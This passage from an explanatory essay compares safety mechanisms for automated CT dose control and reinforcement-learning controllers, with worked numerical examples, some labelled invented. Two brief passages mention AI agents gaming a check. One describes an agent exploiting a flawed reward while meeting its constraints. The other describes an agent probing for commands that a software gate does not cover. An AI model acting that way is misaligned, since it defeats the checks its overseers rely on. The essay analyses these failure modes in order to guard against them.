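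Q′(D*) = λ.

This solution exists only if λ lies between the slope at the lowest permitted dose and the slope at the limit. With a smaller λ the controller still chooses the limit, and with a larger one it chooses the minimum. Both outcomes occurred in the liver-scan study by Zou and colleagues, where even with a dose penalty the best-scoring protocol used the maximum of 150 mAs for seven of the 12 test patients and the minimum of 25 mAs for three. More closely spaced exposure settings might have moved some patients away from the extremes.

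For a score based on how visible a lesion is, the square-root rule for noise gives Q(D) = a√D, where a is larger for patients whose lesions are easier to see. Setting the slope equal to λ gives

D* = (a/2λ)².

Halving λ therefore quadruples the dose, and a λ just 10% too low raises it by 23%.

Designers of heating controllers face the same choice when they weigh energy against comfort. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, notes that the ratio of the two weights sets the trade-off. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect in a simulated house with a heat pump. At the lowest comfort weights, the best-scoring action was to leave the house unheated. At the highest weight in the main comparison, three algorithms used the same energy to within 2%, so the weight mattered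 more than the algorithm. They also cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial.

### One price for every patient

A single λ applies the same penalty per milligray to every patient and gives each extra point of visibility the same value. Suppose λ is 0.125 per mGy, and one patient has a clear lesion (a = 1) and another a faint one (a = 0.5). The table compares the doses that maximise the score with the same two doses swapped between the patients. "Correct" is the idealised observer's success rate at picking the image with the lesion.

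| | Clear lesion | Faint lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Dose that maximises the score | 16 mGy | 4 mGy |
| Visibility (d′) | 4 | 1 |
| Correct | 99.8% | 76% |
| Dose after swapping | 4 mGy | 16 mGy |
| Visibility (d′) | 2 | 2 |
| Correct | 92% | 92% |

Swapping the doses raises the average from 88% to 92% with no extra radiation. The patient with the faint lesion is worse off under the original score because radiation does little to make a faint lesion more visible. The patient with the clear lesion is also worse off, receiving four times the dose that would give 92%. An audit that recorded only doses could not detect the problem, because it would show one scan at 16 mGy and one at 4 mGy both before and after the swap.

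The linear penalty does maximize total visibility for a given total dose. The fault is in adding visibility up, which assumes that going from 3 to 4 helps a patient as much as going from 1 to 2. If the score were the chance of a correct answer, the best division of the same 20 mGy would be about 7 mGy for the clear lesion and 13 mGy for the faint one, with an average chance of 93%. Even under that score, the best division would give little dose to a lesion that no permitted dose could show clearly.

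A single λ also ignores differences in risk, since a child and a very ill adult pay the same price per milligray.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that maximising expected outcomes does not guarantee each person's safety. It defines harm by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened under another action, and adjusts the training data for the risk of harm before fitting a policy. In CT, a natural comparison would be the hospital's standard protocol. The method would still have to estimate the outcome under that protocol, because nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient.

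### What safe reinforcement learning guarantees

*Safe reinforcement learning* adds explicit constraints to the usual task of maximising a reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers several ways to do this, which differ in whether they restrict an average, a probability or every state the machine can enter.

A *constrained decision process* restricts an average. At each step, the policy receives a reward r and incurs a cost c. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which the policy has to

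maximise the expected total of r, while keeping the expected total of c below d.

The threshold d applies to the average over many runs. If 99 patients receive 9 mGy and one receives 109 mGy, the average is 10 mGy and the policy meets a 10 mGy budget. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a planner can satisfy such a budget and still allow a few severe violations.

Averaging over time can hide violations too. Pandit and colleagues note that if a constrained quantity alternates between slightly above and slightly below its limit, the excesses and shortfalls cancel, even though the policy breaks the limit half the time. Their method counts only the excesses. In simulations of a quadrotor and a building, its violations were between a ninth and a sixth of those from methods that allow cancellation. The basic version still averages each round's value over operating conditions,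 so they also give a version that applies the limit to every condition.

A *shield* is software that blocks or replaces a policy's unsafe actions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) explains that a classical shield guarantees that the system never reaches a bad state, provided that the shield's model of the system is right. It does this by blocking every action that has any chance of leading to a bad state. In a machine with random faults, that may rule out most actions.

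Allowing a small probability of failure makes the guarantee harder to keep. Suppose a coin toss sends a machine into one of two states, each with a risky action that always causes failure, and the limit is failure in at most half of all runs. A policy that takes the risky action in only one state meets this limit, while a policy that takes it in both always fails. The shield observes only the state that came up. To enforce the limit, it has to forbid the risky action in at least one state, which interferes with a policy that takes the risk only in that state and would have met the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can enforce such a limit without interfering with at least one safe policy.

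A *control barrier function*, h, measures how much margin remains before the machine leaves its safe set. It is zero at the edge. One common form permits an action only if

h(next) ≥ (1 − α) × h(now),

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, no action can use more than half of the remaining margin. If the limit on a patient's cumulative CTDIvol is 1,000 mGy and earlier scans used 600, the margin is 400. A filter based on this rule would cut a proposed 300 mGy scan to 200. It would keep the total below 1,000, but it would also accept a 50 mGy scan where 10 would do.

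This guarantee also depends on the model. In a simulation in *HJB-based online safety-embedded critic learning for uncertain systems with self-triggered mechanism* (2025), a controller with a basic barrier constraint kept an uncertain system stable but lost the safety guarantee. Controllers with a more robust constraint avoided an obstacle.

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, recommend using a language model as a slow supervisor that adjusts targets every few seconds or minutes, while a fast controller with proven stability runs the machine and a filter checks the model's outputs. If the model's errors have a known bound, engineers can bound their effect on the machine. Du and Chan offer this as a design template and say the field still lacks formal stability proofs.

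A stable controller will reach its target even if the target is bad, as a CT exposure controller does when somebody sets its noise target too strictly. A proof of stability would hold for that scanner both before and after the change.

### Limits on the wrong quantity

All these guarantees concern quantities that someone has chosen and written down. *Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes between hazards that the constraint omits and hazards that it includes but underestimates. Both occur in fluoroscopy, where US law does not limit the total dose and the display can understate it. A more accurate display would fix only the understatement.

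In each case, the quantity being limited is easier to measure or check than the one that causes the harm. The ion trap's gate can cap the power of two channels separately without limiting their combined power in one beam. A limit on CTDIvol does not restrict scan length, and the exposure index in digital radiography measures radiation at the detector instead of at the patient's skin.

The score can also be flawed even when every constraint is correct. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that an agent can satisfy all its safety constraints and still exploit a reward that doesn't capture what its designers wanted. Heavy smoothing to pass a noise check would be one example.

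Engineers can add a limit once they know which quantity lacks one, and they often learn that from an injury. Hair loss exposed the overdoses from perfusion scans, but a slightly higher cancer risk produces no such visible sign.

### Small increases across a million scans

Suppose a new setting raises the dose by 20% on a type of scan that averages 8 mSv, and hospitals perform a million of these scans. Each patient receives an extra 1.6 mSv, about two thirds of a year's natural background radiation. ICRP's *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) puts the combined harm from cancer and heritable effects at about 5% per sievert, and most of that is cancer. The expected number of extra cancers is therefore about

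1,000,000 × 0.0016 Sv × 0.05 per Sv = 80.

The Oxford estimate of one cancer per 10,000 mSv would double this to 160. The two estimates differ partly in how they extrapolate from high doses to low ones.

No warning would appear, because the CTDIvol would stay far below the thresholds in CT Dose Check. For an abdominal CT, 8 mSv corresponds to a CTDIvol of about 12 mGy, which the new setting would raise to about 14. A reference-level audit might also miss the change, because a hospital that went from 9 to 10.8 mGy would still be below a diagnostic reference level of 12.

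Counting cancers afterwards wouldn't reveal the 80 extra cases either. At the background rate in the Oxford review, about 420,000 of the million patients would develop cancer anyway, and that number would typically vary by about 500 by chance.

ICRP calls it inappropriate to use collective dose, the sum of the doses received by a group, to project risk. In particular, it advises against calculating cancer deaths by adding up trivial individual doses. Its later guidance, ICRP (2021), again presents collective dose as a tool for optimising doses to workers and the public.

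The caution is reasonable because the cancer risk from low doses in adults is uncertain. The sum is more useful for comparing two settings. If both give adequate images, the lower one avoids 1,600 sieverts of collective dose, and a hospital can prefer it without treating 80 cancers as an exact figure.

### Feedback in one direction

Exposure creep arose because radiologists complained about grainy images but rarely about high doses. Whether settings drift under this kind of feedback depends on the balance between upward and downward corrections.

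In an invented example, the technologist raises the dose by 25% after each complaint, and the department lowers it by 5% every month. Undoing one increase takes between four and five monthly cuts, so the dose settles where radiologists complain about once every four or five months. A complete absence of complaints can therefore be a sign that the dose is too high.

Because of the monthly cut, some patients receive images that a radiologist finds too grainy. A department could limit this by testing lower settings on phantoms or adding artificial noise to existing images.

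One-sided pressure can also push the dose too low, which is the complaint against ALARA at nuclear plants. Medicare's CT measure avoids this in principle, because it counts both noisy images and high doses against a hospital.

### One policy in many hospitals

If many hospitals use the same learned policy, they may all make the same mistake, and comparing the hospitals will not reveal it. This is an inference from how DRLs work, not an observed effect, and the numbers below are invented.

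Suppose the five hospitals with the lowest doses, of the eight in the worked example of a DRL, install the same policy, which gives a standard patient 11.5 mGy.

| | Eight separate choices | Five hospitals share a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Median doses, in order | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 13, 18 mGy | 11, 11.5 (five times), 13, 18 mGy |
| Average at the five hospitals | 8 mGy | 11.5 mGy |
| DRL (75th percentile) | 12 mGy | 12.25 mGy |
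| Achievable dose (median) | 9.5 mGy | 11.5 mGy |
| Hospitals above the DRL | 2 | 2 |

The dose rises by 44% on average at the five hospitals, but all five pass both the old DRL and the new one. The achievable dose rises to match the policy. The survey no longer contains the hospital that managed with 6 mGy, so nobody reading it would learn that such a low dose was possible.

The shared policy also removes the independence that makes a comparison informative. Write each hospital's dose as

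dose = right dose + policy's error + local variation.

When two hospitals that use the same policy compare doses, the policy's error appears in both figures and cancels out, leaving only local variation. Hospitals that choose their own protocols make different errors, which the comparison can reveal.

The total harm changes as well. Suppose 50 hospitals of equal size each make their own error, typically 20% too high or too low. The errors mostly offset each other, so the average dose is off by only about 20%/√50, or 3%. If all 50 hospitals instead use one policy with a 20% error, the average is off by the full 20%. The million-scan example is the case where that error is upwards.

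Sharing a policy also has advantages. The hospital at 18 mGy would cut its dose by more than a third if it adopted this policy. A developer with data from every site could detect a small error sooner than any single hospital, and one update would correct it everywhere. The University of California hospitals reduced their doses by agreeing on common standards, so uniform practice can help when the standard is well chosen.

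To maintain an outside check, regulators could keep the survey from before the policy was in use and compare later doses with it. Some hospitals could also continue to set their own protocols. Neither step shows which dose is right. To determine that, radiologists have to test whether they can still answer the clinical question from lower-dose images.

### The cost of limits set too tight

A lower limit prevents some harm within the permitted range, but it can also prevent useful work. If a patient needs 40 mGy for a clear image, a limit of 20 mGy makes the image 41% noisier, and a limit of 10 mGy doubles the noise. The limit doesn't degrade the images of average-sized patients, so an average over all patients would understate the harm to those who need a higher dose.

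Tight limits can even raise the dose. Suppose a hospital lowers the dose for large patients from 20 to 15 mGy, and a fraction p of the scans are too poor to use and must be repeated once. The average dose per patient becomes 15 × (1 + p), which exceeds the original 20 mGy if more than a third of the scans fail. This calculation leaves out any lesions that radiologists miss.

Liebeskind and colleagues tested heating controllers at the highest comfort weight in their main comparison against versions meant to enforce the comfort limits strictly. The strict version of a controller that plans with a model of the house used 7% more energy, and strict versions of two learned controllers used about 30% more. Discomfort fell by 11% to 43%. Near strict enforcement, avoiding an hour at one degree outside the comfort range took roughly 100 times as much energy as it did at low comfort weights.

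None of the strict controllers kept the house within the limits all the time, which was impossible because some runs started outside the range and the house had no cooling. The learned controllers used a penalty that increased for as long as violations continued. In all ten training runs, the penalty reached the maximum of 100 that the researchers had set, so it became a large, hand-chosen weight that largely determined the energy use.

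People also find ways around limits that obstruct their work. Some radiologists warned the FDA about this problem in fluoroscopy. An agent rewarded for finishing a task could have a similar incentive to look for commands that a gate doesn't cover.

### The five mechanisms compared

The timing of a check determines which errors it can stop. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes blocking an action beforehand from penalising it afterwards, and adds monitoring while the action is under way. In simulations, the paper's system blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and other systems that screened actions in advance did about equally well. The paper's system, which monitors continuously, also detected 61.3% of the violations that arose during execution, while the others detected none. Fluoroscopy also needs monitoring during the action, because the dose builds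 up after the doctor presses the pedal.

| Mechanism | What it checks | When it acts | What it misses | Case that shows this | Cost if too tight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware interlock | A physical quantity, such as beam output or turntable position | As soon as a sensor detects danger | A normal beam that is wrong for the patient | Interlocks contained the Therac-20's software bug, but such devices cannot detect a bad treatment plan | Treatment stops when continuing would be safer |
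| Software gate | Commands or simulated scripts, against preset bounds | Before the machine acts | Cumulative effects without their own bound, and permitted commands that achieve nothing | The ion-trap gate can pass two safe channels that overload one beam | The gate blocks useful experiments |
| Alert | A planned scan, sometimes added to earlier ones | After planning and before exposure | Increases below the threshold, and high doses that an operator confirms without thinking | CT Dose Check would catch the Cedars-Sinai overdose but not a doubled abdominal dose | Operators learn to dismiss warnings |
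| Reference-level audit | The typical dose in a group, compared with other hospitals | Weeks or months after exposure | Patients already scanned, small groups with high doses, and errors that most hospitals share | Digital detectors raised doses at many hospitals at about the same time | Hospitals investigate sound protocols or accept poor images |
| Learned policy | Data about one case, judged by a score | While choosing the settings | Whatever the score omits, and patients for whom extra dose adds few points | The CT liver score favoured the lowest exposure for the three hardest lesions | A heavy dose penalty makes images too grainy to use |
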